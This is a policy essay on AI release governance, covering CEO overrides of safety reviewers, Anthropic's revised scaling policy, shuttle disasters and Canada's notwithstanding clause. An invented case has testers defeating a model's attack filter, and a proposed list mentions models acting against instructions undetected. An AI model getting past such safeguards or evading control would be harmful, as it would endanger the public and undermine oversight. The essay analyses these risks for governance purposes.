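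Anthropic relies more on approval than on announcement, since its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Disclosure has a lower threshold. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies its decision even partly by marginal risk, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to alert the public and push for regulation.

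Approval by two more bodies is a stronger check than an announcement, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. That may fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy and is one of the two people whose decision would need approval.

An argument from marginal risk is also easy to abuse. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's exception grew. The original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version extended the exception to any case where a developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that a company with a commitment to pause and such an escape clause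 has an incentive to argue that the added risk is small, even when it isn't.

Neither company's rule applies to the simplest case, in which the reviewer objects, no rival is involved, and the chief executive wants to release the model anyway.

### A model rule

A company could cover that case with a short rule. This one is only an illustration, and no developer has adopted it.

1. Only the chief executive may override a block, by signing a dated declaration. The chief executive may not delegate this power.
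2. The declaration includes the reviewer's complete finding. Nobody but the reviewer may edit it.
3. The chief executive states whether they dispute the finding or accept it and believe the benefits justify the risk, and gives reasons.
4. The declaration specifies who will get the model, on what conditions, and which events will end the release early.
5. The override expires after at most 90 days. The chief executive cannot waive this limit, and can renew the override only with a new finding and a new declaration.
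6. At least five working days before release, the company sends the declaration to the board and to an outside body that it has named in advance.
7. On the day of release, the company publishes a summary that names the chief executive and covers the finding, the reasons, the conditions and the expiry date. It may leave out details that would help an attacker, if the outside body agrees that they would.
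8. The reviewer may publish a reply alongside the summary, subject to the same exception, and continues to test the model.
9. A declaration that does not meet these requirements has no effect, and staff may not release the model.

The last clause is the opposite of Victoria's subsection 9. It can work only if someone who doesn't report to the chief executive checks the declaration, and the outside body is the obvious candidate. That body would check only whether the declaration is complete, not whether the decision is wise.

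Clause 1 makes one person responsible for the decision, much as British officials can make a minister put a contested instruction in writing. There is a case for involving more people. The UK Government's *HMG Veto Policy* covered ministers' power to overrule the information commissioner, who could order the release of government documents. It reserved this veto for exceptional circumstances and required the Cabinet to decide collectively, and the veto certificate then went to both Houses of Parliament. A collective decision makes a rash override less likely, but it also spreads the blame. The model rule instead gives the board five days' warning, which is long enough for it to stop a release if it has the power and wants to.

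The rule does not require exceptional circumstances. Victoria's experience suggests that a determined executive would just assert them, and a specific account of the risks and benefits gives outsiders more to check than that assertion would.

### An invented release

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in the software that runs power stations. A filter is supposed to stop the model from writing working attacks. In 50 tests by skilled attackers, the filter fails three times, and the company allows only one failure. The reviewer blocks the release and estimates that a repair will take two months.

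Management first proposes a narrower release, to 200 vetted security firms for 90 days. The reviewer says no, because the limit applies to any customer outside the company. The chief executive now has to drop the plan or sign a declaration.

She could dispute the finding because 50 tests is a small sample. The filter failed three of them, or 6%, against the 2% that the limit implies, but a filter with a true failure rate of 2% would fail at least three about 8% of the time by chance. The reviewer could answer that chance may also have made the filter look better than it is. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a sample, runs from about 1% to about 17%. The test is decent evidence that the filter misses the standard, and the filter's true failure rate could be far higher than 6%.

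So she accepts the finding and argues from the benefits. The 200 firms protect hundreds of power stations, and she expects them to find and fix dangerous weaknesses during the two months the repair would take. Having accepted the finding, she can't later claim that the filter was good enough.

Her conditions also need to reduce the risk. Suppose a dishonest employee at one of the firms makes ten independent attempts to get an attack past the filter, each with a 6% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 46%. If the company suspends an account the first time the filter blocks an attack, the employee succeeds only if the first attempt works, so the chance falls to 6%. The declaration therefore requires automatic suspension. It also requires the company to keep the model on its own computers and to end the release at once if any customer obtains a working attack.

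The board and the outside body get the declaration on a Monday, and the company can release the model a week later. The public summary gives the test result, the limit and the chief executive's name, but not the trick that defeated the filter. In a reply published beside it, the reviewer points out that the company had vetted firms but not their individual employees, and that one person with several accounts would get several first attempts. The chief executive may have a good answer to this, but if not, customers and journalists now know to ask about it.

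The repair should be finished by day 90. If the new filter fails no more than one test in 50, the reviewer can sign off and the company no longer needs an override. If it fails three in 50 again, access ends unless the chief executive signs another declaration. If she says again that a repair is two months away, she will have to explain what happened to the last one.

An expiry date can't undo everything, though. If an employee obtains a working attack on day 10 and shares it, it will still work on day 91. The rule makes the chief executive answerable for that risk, but the people who depend on the power stations would suffer most of the harm.

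### Would a formal override make overriding respectable?

Someone who wants a safety reviewer's blocks to matter could object that a formal override procedure would make overrides routine. While a company has no such procedure, an executive who overrules the reviewer is breaking a norm, and colleagues may resign or complain. Once a procedure exists, the executive is following the rules. The first override might be agonising, but by the fifth, staff will have a template, and people will start to treat the reviewer's limit as a starting point for negotiation.

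Newman sees nothing shameful in a legislature acting on its own reading of rights, so it doesn't trouble him if using the clause becomes respectable. A company can't make the same argument, because its chief executive has no mandate from the people at risk. Overruling a reviewer ought therefore to be uncomfortable.

Changes to Anthropic's policy give the objection some support. Until February 2026, the company implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It then dropped that language and introduced Risk Reports. Williams and Freund observe that releasing a model without adequate safeguards under the old policy would have attracted intense public scrutiny. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but still defends the release will not provoke the same reaction.

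They still prefer the new arrangement, because they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused. They think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep a commitment it won't follow. They also relay one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to make the finding. An open override weakens that incentive, because management can accept the finding and still go ahead.

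A company could also make it harder for overrides to become routine by publishing a running count of them or requiring the board's approval for a third in the same year. Canadian legislatures offer the longest record for testing whether having to declare an override deters anyone.

How much the objection matters depends on what the company does now. If the chief executive can already reject the reviewer's advice without telling the public, as at OpenAI, requiring management to declare an override makes rejecting the advice harder. At a company where a reviewer's refusal stops a release, the same rule would give management a power it doesn't have now. Anthropic's policy could be read either way, so adopting the model rule there might strengthen the officer's position or quietly take away a veto.

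## The view that some safety blocks should be beyond management's reach

A company could instead put the reviewer's veto in writing and make it final. Management could then fix the model, produce better evidence or give up the launch, but it could not override the veto by signing a declaration.

The case for putting some safety blocks beyond management's reach starts with harms that can't be undone after an override expires. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, public knowledge of who signed the override declaration won't help the people who fall ill.

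Those people also have no say. A patient can agree to a dangerous operation because she is the one who may die from it. Someone who lives near a power station can read the company's summary on the day of release but cannot refuse the risk.

A company can expect to profit from a release that is bad for the public. Suppose an early release earns it $300 million and carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the public $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But the company can't lose more than it has. If it is worth $20 billion, its own expected loss is $200 million, which leaves it $100 million ahead on average. Its chief executive could explain this honestly in a declaration and still have a financial reason to sign. Executives also have consciences and reputations, so the temptation is weaker than this calculation suggests, but it still exists.

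These arguments don't cover every block. A reviewer may object to a harm that is small, that the company can remedy, or that falls on customers who knowingly accepted it. An open override looks much more reasonable in those cases.

### A rule that universities cannot override

American research institutions already work under a binding block. Before a university can run a federally funded study on human volunteers, an institutional review board usually has to approve it. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) let university officials reject a study the board has approved, but forbid them to approve one it hasn't. The Food and Drug Administration's rule, eCFR's *Review by institution*, uses the same wording for research the agency regulates.

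A board has at least five members. At least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study can't take part in reviewing it, except to supply information. If the board turns a study down, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm.

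The board has to find the risks to volunteers reasonable in relation to the benefits they might get and the knowledge the study might produce. This partly answers the complaint that safety reviewers consider only one side of a decision. But under the regulations, it is supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying that knowledge. An AI developer couldn't copy that rule, because most of the danger in releasing a model comes from what people do with it later.

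Even this block can be overridden, but not by the university that wants to run the study. The head of a federal department may waive the rules for particular research if the replacement procedures respect the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. The department must normally publish a notice in advance that justifies the waiver. The health department's *Federal Register Notices for Secretarial Waiver* lists five notices from 1982 to 2003, on emergency research, studies in prisons and a set of Medicaid projects.

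### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of the booster rockets. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how, the night before, managers had reversed a recommendation against launching. The case supports binding blocks less directly than one might expect.

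Engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature in Florida could fall to 18°F (−8°C). They feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal in time. In a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programmes, told NASA that he could not recommend a launch.

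Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, disputed the engineers' reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line.

The break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch. Boisjoly testified that Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

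Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay because of the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships. NASA managers told him they would pass on his concerns "in advisory capacity". Mulloy and his boss then called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They discussed the ships and, briefly, the ice, but not the O-rings.

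Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center. Mulloy said he had considered the matter resolved and one for his own level to handle. In July 1985, after earlier O-ring damage, NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director had not known about the constraint or the waivers either.

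The clearest lesson is that objections have to reach the people at the top. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would have waited. Such claims are easy to make after seven deaths, but Hardy's reluctance to go against the contractor suggests that NASA managers did take a formal objection seriously.

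That reluctance also makes Challenger an awkward example for supporters of binding blocks. Hardy had more or less promised to treat Thiokol's objection as binding, so the launch depended on Thiokol withdrawing it. Nobody overrode the objection. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves, at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. A binding block would have helped only if it had belonged to the engineers and the company's managers could not withdraw it.

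### What NASA built after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had required engineers to prove there was a danger without the images that might have proved it. Lund had described the same problem in 1986. His team had tried to prove that the booster would fail, and gave way when they couldn't. Anyone who writes a binding block therefore has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, because if the reviewer must prove danger, management can avoid a block by refusing to fund the test.

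The board also found that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed shuttle items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The model rule's expiry date should prevent such long gaps in review, provided that each renewal gets real scrutiny.

As a remedy, the board's report, as published by Spaceflight Now, called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". One board member, Stephen Turcotte, told Warwick that the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins". The chairman, Harold Gehman, wanted a process that would still work once pressure over cost and schedule returned. He did not want to depend on top managers stepping in at the last moment, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need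 For NASA Reorganization*.

The Columbia accident supports a binding block better than Challenger does. Warnings also failed to reach upper management in 2003, but the managers in charge of the flight knew about the foam strike and knew that engineers wanted pictures. One of them had described the rationale for flying after an earlier strike as "lousy". Telling those managers more would not have been enough, and the board that investigated the accident wanted to take away their power to waive safety requirements.

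NASA put an Independent Technical Authority in its Chief Engineer's office. A task group reviewing the changes reported, in a document on SpaceRef, that shuttle managers no longer directly controlled technical requirements. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* later described separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, explained in *The Role of Governance* that the technical and programme chains of command met only at the top. The administrator could therefore overrule a technical objection, but a programme manager could not.

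The agency tested this arrangement in June 2006, when the shuttle Discovery was due to fly. Its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, refused to concur with the launch because foam might break off the fuel tank's ice-frost ramps. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". O'Connor said he voted no partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

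Griffin decided to launch and defended the decision in public. In remarks collected in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he argued that even if foam struck the shuttle, the crew would reach orbit safely and could then attempt a repair or wait for rescue. NASA released documents from the review. O'Connor and Scolese still thought engineers should redesign the ramps before the launch, but in *NASA’s Chief Engineer, Safety Officer Weigh in on STS-121 Launch Decision* they called Griffin's decision informed.

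Discovery flew in July and returned safely. That is little evidence that Griffin judged the risk correctly, since shuttles had also returned safely from 24 flights before Challenger was lost. But the procedure was a great improvement on 1986, because the objections were in writing, they reached the person in charge, and he put his name to his reasons. The Columbia board had asked for something close to a binding block, but what NASA ended up with at the top of the agency was more like a declared override.

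Reviewers' independence also does not last unless someone maintains it. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) examined a different set of reviewers, the Standing Review Boards, and found that NASA had given its mission directorates complete control over the reviews of their own programmes.

### Cautious reviewers and softened findings

Griffin thought programme staff would always want to keep to cost and schedule, while technical staff would want "to do things perfectly, regardless of cost or schedule". If O'Connor and Scolese had held a binding veto, Discovery would have stayed on the ground until engineers redesigned the ramps. An AI developer's safety reviewer has similar incentives to the technical staff, because people will blame the reviewer for a disaster that follows a sign-off, but hardly anyone will trace a death to a useful model that arrived six months late.

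One reply is that a mistaken block usually just delays a release, while a mistaken release may do irreversible harm. This is true, but a delay can also lead to deaths, for instance if the model would have sped up work on a vaccine. Making every block binding would probably do a lot of this kind of harm.

A better reply is to limit what the block covers. O'Connor and Scolese accepted Griffin's decision because they thought the foam threatened the vehicle but not the crew. If their block had been binding only for threats to the crew, Griffin could still have launched, but nobody could have overruled them on a danger to the astronauts' lives.

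The other common objection, which supporters of advisory review also raise, is that reviewers will come under pressure to soften any finding that automatically stops a product. Anthropic gave a version of this worry as a reason for abandoning its old policy, and Thiokol's half-hour break is a fair example of how such pressure works.

A company can make it harder for a reviewer to soften a finding by setting the standard before the results come in. In the invented release, the limit was one failure in 50 tests, and the reviewer can't easily turn three failures into one. The company can also keep the reviewer's first finding on file and send the board every later version. Under that rule, Lund's chart with its 53°F limit would have gone to Aldrich along with the reversal.

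Fixed standards work less well for new dangers. Boisjoly told NASA that he couldn't quantify his concern, because nobody had tested the seals properly in that kind of cold. A rule could treat missing evidence as grounds for a block, which would have stopped the Challenger launch. But it would also make over-caution worse, since there is always some test that nobody has run. This is another reason to limit binding blocks to the gravest harms, where the danger justifies stopping for lack of evidence.

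### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

An AI company writes its own safety policy, so if a block becomes too burdensome, it can amend the policy and proceed in compliance with the new version. A university doesn't have this option because it can't repeal the federal regulations that bind it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The October 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the pause commitment.

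Anthropic said that the danger to society depends on all developers rather than any one. If it paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor reported that one board member had written in favour of flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Unlike Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, Anthropic's board could lift its own restrictions.

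Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with recommendations for the whole industry and a list of what Anthropic would do whatever its rivals did. Alongside its new Risk Reports, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It still promised to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research. If Anthropic were clearly ahead, it would wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. If all its closest rivals could make such an argument about their own models, it would wait until its safeguards were as good as theirs. Anthropic would judge whether these conditions applied.

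Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, and on balance they came to accept the new policy. But they think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that an actual pause would have credibly signalled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act together. They also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will now weaken them. Many people had understood the old commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for never correcting that impression.

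NASA faced a similar complaint after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A critique on SpaceRef argued that turning mandatory achievements into goals as soon as they prove difficult "sends a strong message to everyone that nothing is mandatory".

Anthropic may be right about what a lone pause would achieve, and its account doesn't suggest that management was trying to get around a reviewer's block on a particular model. Even so, the change shows that the pause commitment was never beyond management's reach, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments for the board to approve. An amendment can also do more than an override. The February amendment applied to every later model and had no expiry date, whereas an override under the model rule would cover one release for 90 days.

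Canadian politicians can't get round the limits of section 33 so easily. A premier with a majority can pass an override in days, but making an exempt right, such as the right to vote, subject to the notwithstanding clause would take a constitutional amendment. That generally requires resolutions from both houses of Parliament and from the legislatures of at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the population of all the provinces. Two large packages of constitutional amendments failed, one in 1990 and the other in 1992.

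A company can imitate some of this. It could require the consent of a body that doesn't share in its profits, whereas Anthropic's board need only consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It could also publish each amendment six months before it takes effect, and not apply it to models already under review. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. A waiting period would have let critics respond to the February change while the old commitment still stood, though it would not have prevented the change. Only a law would put the rule fully beyond the company's control, as the federal regulations do for universities.

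### A short list of findings

A company doesn't have to choose one rule for every block. Section 33 covers some rights and leaves others out, and a safety policy could do the same. The chief executive could override most findings by open declaration, but not those on a short list. Here is one possible list, which no developer has adopted:

1. The model could significantly help people make biological or chemical weapons capable of mass killing, and testers have got past its safeguards.
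2. The company plans to publish the weights of a model that is safe only with safeguards that other people could remove.
3. The company can't reliably detect or stop the model when it acts against instructions.
4. Management has prevented the reviewer from running a required test, or has altered a finding.

The first three findings concern harm that could spread far beyond the company's customers and that the company might be unable to undo. The fourth protects the override procedure. Canadian legislatures can't use section 33 to suspend elections, and this limit matters because voters are supposed to judge how legislatures use the clause. Similarly, a chief executive shouldn't be able to sign a declaration if she has tampered with the finding it is based on.

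The hypothetical power-station model would probably stay off the list. Its filter failed too often, but the company could watch 200 vetted customers closely and end their access, so the chief executive could still sign a declaration and answer for it. The second item on the list would, however, prevent her from publishing the model's weights.

Management would have no vote on lifting or waiving a listed block. The reviewer could lift one after a repair and a new test. For a real emergency, the company could let an outside body grant a waiver with a published justification, modeled on the human-subjects rules.

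The hardest arguments would be over wording. A chief executive who can't override a finding of "significant" help with weapons has a reason to argue that the help is only moderate, so someone else has to settle that question. Under the human-subjects rules, the federal department, not the university, makes the final judgement on whether the regulations cover a study. An AI company could give the decision to the reviewer, with an appeal to the outside body.

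## Has open declaration restrained Canadian legislatures?

The model rule for open overrides assumes that a chief executive who must sign and publish a declaration will overrule the reviewer less often, or at least for better reasons. Canadian legislatures have had to declare their overrides publicly since 1982, so their record is a test of that assumption.

Early commentators mostly expected the declaration requirement to restrain legislatures. Brosseau and Dodsworth collect several of their predictions. Gérard La Forest, an appeal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, guessed in 1983 that overrides would be rare because declarations against the Charter would be unpopular. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg expected political opposition to have the same effect. The law professor Paul Weiler thought no government could risk an override unless it was certain of "widespread support".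 Weiler's prediction has held up fairly well, but relying on publicity is a problem because a law can have widespread support and still seriously harm a small group.

### Counting the overrides

Adams and Bower (2023) note that scholars dispute how often legislatures have used the clause, partly because some count laws that never came into force. Quebec makes counting harder. Its government refused to sign the 1981 constitutional deal and, in protest, had the legislature add an override to every existing Quebec law and to each new one until 1985. These could be counted as one override or as hundreds.

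The table below counts a law once if a legislature passed it with a declaration, even if it never took effect. It leaves out renewals and failed bills. The entries up to August 2024 follow Brosseau and Dodsworth. The source for the two Alberta laws of 2025 is Hannaford's *Saving Canada from juristocracy* (2026), a defence of the clause written for an advocacy group, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms. The source for Quebec's two latest laws is *We're notwithstanding for this*, a critical account by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA).

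| Period | Quebec | Other legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–1988 | Every law until 1985, then occasional uses, including the sign law of 1988 | 2: Yukon (1982, never in force), Saskatchewan (1986) |
| 1989–2017 | A few new uses and many renewals | 1: Alberta (2000) |
| 2018–December 2026 | 4: 2019, 2022, 2025, 2026 | 6: Saskatchewan (2018, never in force, and 2023), Ontario (2021, and 2022, since repealed), Alberta (two in 2025) |

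Canadian legislatures have used the notwithstanding clause in at least ten laws since 2018. The federal Parliament has never used it, according to The Canadian Press' *An explainer on the notwithstanding clause and how governments have used it* (2026).

Outside Quebec, legislatures passed three laws invoking the notwithstanding clause in the 36 years to 2017 and six in the nine years since. The formal requirements for a declaration have not changed since 1988, so something else must have kept governments from using the clause more often before 2018.

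In December 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French. Four days later the province responded with a bill that used the notwithstanding clause to keep outdoor signs in French only. Clifford Lincoln, a Quebec minister, resigned in protest. Anger in the rest of Canada helped to defeat the package of constitutional amendments that failed in 1990, and for years afterwards politicians outside Quebec treated the clause as politically dangerous. In 1998 Alberta's government proposed an override to limit compensation for people whom the province had forcibly sterilised, but withdrew the bill after a public outcry.

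So publicity can deter a government, but the effect seems to wear off. In 2021 Ontario used the notwithstanding clause to restore limits on political advertising that a court had struck down. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *A Call to Action Final Report* (2025) describes a milder public reaction than in 2018, when the same government moved to use the clause in a dispute over Toronto's city council. According to the report, each use tends to make the next one less remarkable. Critics of a formal override procedure in a company would predict the same pattern.

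More overrides do not necessarily mean more misuse. Kahana (2023), in *The Notwithstanding Clause in Canada*, reviewed every use in the clause's first forty years and found that most were temporary, eased a transition or improved somebody's position. He classed three as tyrannical, two of them in the last four years he studied, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. The count also leaves out overrides that governments considered and dropped, which is where most successful deterrence would be found.

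### Ontario's strike ban of 2022

In early November 2022, about 55,000 education support workers in Ontario were about to go on strike. The provincial legislature passed the Keeping Students in Class Act, which imposed a four-year contract on them, banned the strike and used the notwithstanding clause to protect both measures. According to Hannaford, workers who struck anyway faced fines of up to $4,000 a day, and their union, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, up to $500,000 a day. If all 55,000 had struck, the maximum fines for workers alone would have totaled about $220 million a day, which the province was unlikely to be able to collect.

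The workers walked out. Other unions joined the protests, and many schools closed. The government backed down and went back to bargaining less than two weeks after the bill became law. The legislature repealed the Act and deemed it never to have been in force.

No other override passed since 2018 has collapsed under public pressure like this. The open declaration probably contributed, because other unions could see that the government was willing to shut the courts out of a labour dispute and that they might be next. But a strike ban with fines that large would have caused anger even without an override, so it's hard to tell how much of the reaction was about the clause.

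The government suffered very little electoral damage. Premier Doug Ford's party won another majority in February 2025, more than two years later. In 2022, ministers responded to a much more immediate pressure, since parents had children at home and only a deal with the union would reliably reopen the schools.

### Quebec's secularism law

In 2019, Quebec passed the Act respecting the laicity of the State, usually called Bill 21, which forbids teachers, police officers, prosecutors and some other public employees to wear religious symbols at work. The BCCLA argues that it burdens religious minorities most, particularly Muslim women. The government wrote an override into the bill from the start and applied it to every Charter right that section 33 covers.

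Civil-liberties groups, religious minorities and the federal government have openly criticized the law for years. Even so, Hannaford reports that polls have consistently found that most Quebecers support it, and Premier François Legault's party increased its majority in the 2022 election. The legislature renewed the override in 2024, extended the ban to more public employees and to school volunteers in 2025, and widened it again in spring 2026 under Legault's successor, Christine Fréchette. The Supreme Court largely upheld the original law in November 2026.

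Both overrides were public and both affected people who work in schools, but Ontario's support workers had more power to resist. When they walked out together, schools closed. If a Muslim teacher in Quebec refuses to take off her headscarf, the school can hire somebody else. She also has fewer useful allies, because many of the law's critics, including the federal government, have no vote in a Quebec election. Ontario's workers had the support of other unions in the province.

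Rovinsky (2026), in *The Charter's Missing Safeguard*, draws a stronger conclusion from the Quebec case. He argues that electoral accountability can help keep a restriction on a minority in place when most voters favour it. That seems right. A Quebec premier would probably have lost votes by letting the override lapse, so public attention gave the government a reason to renew it.

People harmed by an override don't always need power of their own to resist it. Alberta's sterilisation survivors could not have shut anything down in 1998, but enough other Albertans took their side. Even people who can cause a major shutdown can't always prevent an override. In October 2025 Alberta used one to end a strike by about 51,000 teachers, which had closed schools to some 730,000 students for three weeks. Xtra's *Provinces’ cavalier use of Notwithstanding Clause a dangerous sign*, an opinion column, recounts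 that the bill passed at about 2:30 in the morning, with no committee hearings and one hour of debate at each stage. People talked of a general strike, but none had happened by the time the column appeared. The teachers returned to work and took the government to court.

In theory, Alberta's teachers had about as much leverage as Ontario's support workers. Three weeks of closed schools may have already used up parents' patience, or the unions may have been less willing to break the law. Either way, the government kept its override because nobody with the power to impose serious consequences for using it chose to do so.

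An override can also make it harder for voters to judge the government that used it. In 2021, Ontario used the clause to cap what unions and other outside groups could spend on political advertising in the year before an election. The caps were in force for the June 2022 election, which the governing party won. Nothing shows that they changed the result, but they restricted advertising by the government's critics just before the vote. The Supreme Court struck the caps down in 2025, by five votes to four, because they violated the right to vote, which section 33 cannot override.

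### What defenders of the clause reply

Many defenders of the clause would reject this test because they don't think a declaration is supposed to discourage anyone. Lougheed told Alberta's legislature in 1983 that the clause was for major questions of public policy and went far beyond correcting miscarriages of justice. On this view, a declaration shows who decided, and the only test is whether the government keeps its voters' support.

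Alberta's current government takes this view. On the day of the Bill 21 ruling, Justice Minister Mickey Amery called the clause "a legitimate constitutional tool" that lets elected governments respond to the priorities and values of the people they represent. He added that Alberta would never hesitate to use every legal tool available (Government of Alberta, *Supreme Court upholds notwithstanding clause*, 2026). Premier Danielle Smith announced on social media that "ALBERTA WINS AGAIN", as quoted in a critical commentary (Climenhaga, *UCP victory claim in Quebec’s Supreme Court Notwithstanding Clause case*, 2026).

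Hannaford points out that governments in Quebec, Ontario and Saskatchewan all won elections after using the clause. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove voters approved of any particular override, only that a government can use one and still win. By his figures, the vote share of Saskatchewan's governing party fell from 60.7% in 2020 to 52.3% in 2024, a year after it used an override to require parental consent when pupils under 16 wanted to change their names or pronouns at school. The override may have contributed to that drop, but we can't be confident that it did, because other issues could have changed votes over those four years. For the same reason, the party's victory is little evidence of whether voters liked the override.

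The defenders have a good answer to the charge that frequent use is illegitimate. But by making it, they also abandon the claim that openness deters overrides, because having to announce an override is no obstacle to a premier who can win applause for it.

A chief executive could similarly present an override as a bold decision to get a useful product past timid reviewers, and customers who want the product might well agree. In the invented case of the power-station model, the 200 security firms would be delighted with the release. Most people who depend on the power stations would never hear of it, which leaves them worse off than Quebec's religious minorities, who at least know about the law. The company's engineers are closer to Ontario's support workers, because the company can't easily release or maintain a model if they refuse to work on it. A declaration will restrain a chief executive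 only if someone who reads it is able and willing to make her regret the decision.

Companies should also learn from Ontario's advertising law. The model rule lets the reviewer publish a reply, but that reply would be of little use if the company could punish the reviewer for writing it or forbid other staff to discuss the release.

### Did the five-year limit make anyone reconsider?

The five-year limit is a second safeguard. An election will normally come before any renewal, so this safeguard doesn't depend on immediate protest. Hogg thought the limit would force legislatures to reconsider each override, often after a change of government.

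Quebec's blanket override ended after a new Liberal government took over in 1985. The government stopped adding declarations to every new law and let the blanket declaration expire. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the legislature never re-enacted it.

The sign law is better evidence that the expiry date restrains legislatures, because the party that passed it was still in power when the override ran out in 1993. The government could have renewed the override, but instead it changed the law to allow other languages on signs as long as French was "markedly predominant", and the new version had no override. Public anger had eased by then, and other pressures may have contributed, but the deadline forced the government to decide whether to renew.

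Other cases are less encouraging. Alberta's override on marriage expired in 2005, but by then the Supreme Court had ruled that only the federal Parliament could decide who may marry, so the override had nothing left to protect. Quebec has renewed older and more obscure overrides dozens of times, with little public discussion.

Bill 21 met every condition Hogg could have asked for. Voters knew what the government had done when they voted three years after the law passed and two years before its renewal, and they gave the government more seats. The government called its renewal law an Act to "preserve the principle of parliamentary sovereignty", which suggests that it was mainly defending its right to decide. A supporter could fairly reply that Quebec did reconsider and reached the same answer.

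Section 33 let Quebec renew its override without looking at any new evidence, such as how many teachers had lost work or whether schools had become more neutral. That is a good reason to keep the model rule's requirement of a new finding before each renewal. Otherwise a chief executive could renew an override every 90 days on the original justification alone.

Two renewal decisions will soon provide more evidence. To keep the clause's protection, Quebec must renew the declaration in its 2022 language law in 2027, and Saskatchewan must renew the one in its law on names and pronouns in 2028.

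Expiry comes too late, however, if the override has already had its effect. Alberta's law bans further teachers' strikes until 2028, but its override can run until 2030. If the government loses the election due in 2027, its successor could repeal the law, but it could not undo the forced end of the teachers' 2025 strike. Similarly, Ontario could not rerun the 2022 election after the Supreme Court struck down its advertising limits.

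### An expiry date for something that can't be withdrawn

The same problem is much worse for an AI model if the company publishes its weights. When an override expires, the company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published copies.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each month that people can use it. Over a three-month hosted release, the total chance is about 3%. If the company publishes the weights, it can't end people's access, and the chance over five years is about 45% if the monthly risk stays the same. In practice, the monthly risk would change. It might fall as defences improve, or rise as people learn to get more out of the model.

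An expiry date could still require the company to stop distributing the weights, withdraw its licence and hold back improved versions. Careful businesses would probably stop using the model if they lost the licence, but somebody who wants to attack a power station would not. The date would also require the chief executive to explain how the decision had turned out, which might improve the next decision.

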